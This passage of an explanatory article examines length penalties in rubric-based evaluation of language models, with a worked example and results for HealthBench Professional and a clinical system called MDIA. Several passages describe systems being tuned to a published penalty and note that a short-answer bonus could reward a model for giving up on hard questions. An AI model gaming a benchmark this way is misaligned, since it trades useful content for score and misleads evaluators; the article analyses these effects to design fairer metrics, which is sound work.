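A slope like this measures the value of added content as well as bias toward length. When the director asked for 2,500 words instead of 1,000, the models added fallback dates, insurance terms and other content that the rubric rewards. If the penalty takes away all of those points, the director is treating real improvements as padding. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own slope reflects the prompt's effect on content as well as on length.

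A better way to correct a biased judge is to estimate the length penalty from a padding test. If the director stretches Plan A from 1,000 to 1,500 words without adding content, and the judge's score rises from 60 to 62, the bias is 4 points per 1,000 words. Plan B is 1,500 words longer than the original Plan A, so the correction subtracts 6 points from its score, and it still leads by 74 to 60. Padding several dozen plans would give stronger evidence, because a 2-point change in one plan could be chance.

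The director might also want to penalise length because reading takes time. The size of that penalty depends on how much the staff value their reading time, which no experiment on judges can determine. The staff could decide, for example, that another 500 words are worth reading only if they meet at least one more criterion. With 20 equal criteria, this comes to 5 points per 500 words, or 10 per 1,000. Plan B would then lose 15 points and win by 65 to 60.

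OpenAI penalizes length both because longer responses have more chances to earn points and because they take longer to read. These reasons can justify penalties of very different sizes. It would be clearer to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it first, then subtract a separate penalty for the reader's time.

### When the effect of length isn't a straight line

Subtracting the same amount for every 1,000 words assumes that each 1,000 adds equally to the score. In the director's data, Plan A's model gained 11 points between 1,000 and 1,750 words but only 5 between 1,750 and 2,500. A fixed rate therefore subtracts too little for the earlier words and too much for the later ones.

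Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found a less regular relationship between length and score on HealthBench Professional. MDIA is a system from the company TietAI that passes clinicians' questions through several specialised agents built on Google's Gemini models. Its answers averaged a rubric score of 47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 68 at 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and 71 at 4,000 to 5,000. Very short answers tended to leave out facts that the rubric required. Above 5,000 characters, the length penalty was larger than the gain from the additional text.

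These bands contain different questions, so they don't show what would happen if the system rewrote the same answer at another length. But they are a reason to doubt the bonus for short answers, which in these data would go to the worst group.

AlpacaEval's tanh and Arena's relative difference both allow for diminishing returns, so they are safer than a straight line when lengths vary widely. But length can affect each model's scores differently, and no curve solves that problem. Plan A's model is ahead at 1,000 words and behind at 2,500, but the adjustment gives it a 2-point lead whatever length the staff need. When the models' order depends on length, reporting the scores at each length is more honest than combining them into one.

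### Writing to the penalty

Developers can tune their systems to a published length penalty. In one version of MDIA, Cruz and Rey-Blanco limited the body of each answer to 3,000 characters and instructed the system to cut wordiness but never content. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

Removing 1,594 characters adds 4.7 points under the HealthBench Professional formula. If both scores include the penalty, as the paper implies, the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The shorter answers probably lost some content that the rubric rewarded, despite the instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. A footnote in the paper describes this as a rise, but the results for each version show a fall. Both changes in the reported score are smaller than the uncertainty in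 a single score, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco put at about 2.3 points.

One purpose of the length penalty is to encourage developers to remove filler, and clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, so a system that shortens its answers to avoid the penalty isn't necessarily cheating. But it may also leave out something the reader needs because including it would lose more points for length than it gains for content. On HealthBench Professional, including a useful but minor point worth 1 out of 100 lowers the score if it takes more than 340 characters.

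The formula's bonus for short answers could reward a model for giving up on difficult questions. A blank reply would gain 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score is only 33.1. Evaluators can avoid this by penalising only the text above the reference length, as TREC did, or by giving the bonus only to answers that meet the essential criteria.

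Raw scores can be gamed in the opposite way, as the results for GPT-3.5 with a more demanding prompt show, so leaving length uncorrected also favours some developers. Publishing both scores makes either kind of gaming easier to spot, because answers written to raise one score will usually do worse on the other.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

Instead of defending a single constant, the director can calculate the penalty at which the two plans tie:

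break-even penalty = difference in score ÷ difference in length

Plan B leads by 20 points and is 1,500 words longer, so the break-even penalty is 13.3 points per 1,000 words, above which Plan A wins.

| Basis of the penalty | Points per 1,000 words | Plan B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 20 |
| Padding test | 4 | 14 |
| Staff's price for reading time | 10 | 5 |
| Plans written at three lengths | 14.7 | −2 |
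| HealthBench Professional | 17.6 | −6 |

Plan B still leads when either of the two penalties that measure something the director cares about, the judge's bias and the staff's time, is applied separately. Together they come to 14 points per 1,000 words, slightly more than the break-even penalty, so Plan A would win by one point. That margin is too small to decide between the plans.

The director should choose the penalty before seeing the scores, because anyone who has seen them can easily find a penalty that makes a favoured model win. Zhao, Yang and colleagues fixed their adjustment procedure on 1 May 2026, before they evaluated any models. OpenAI publishes the raw score and average length beside each adjusted score, so a reader who thinks the penalty is too high can recalculate with a lower one.
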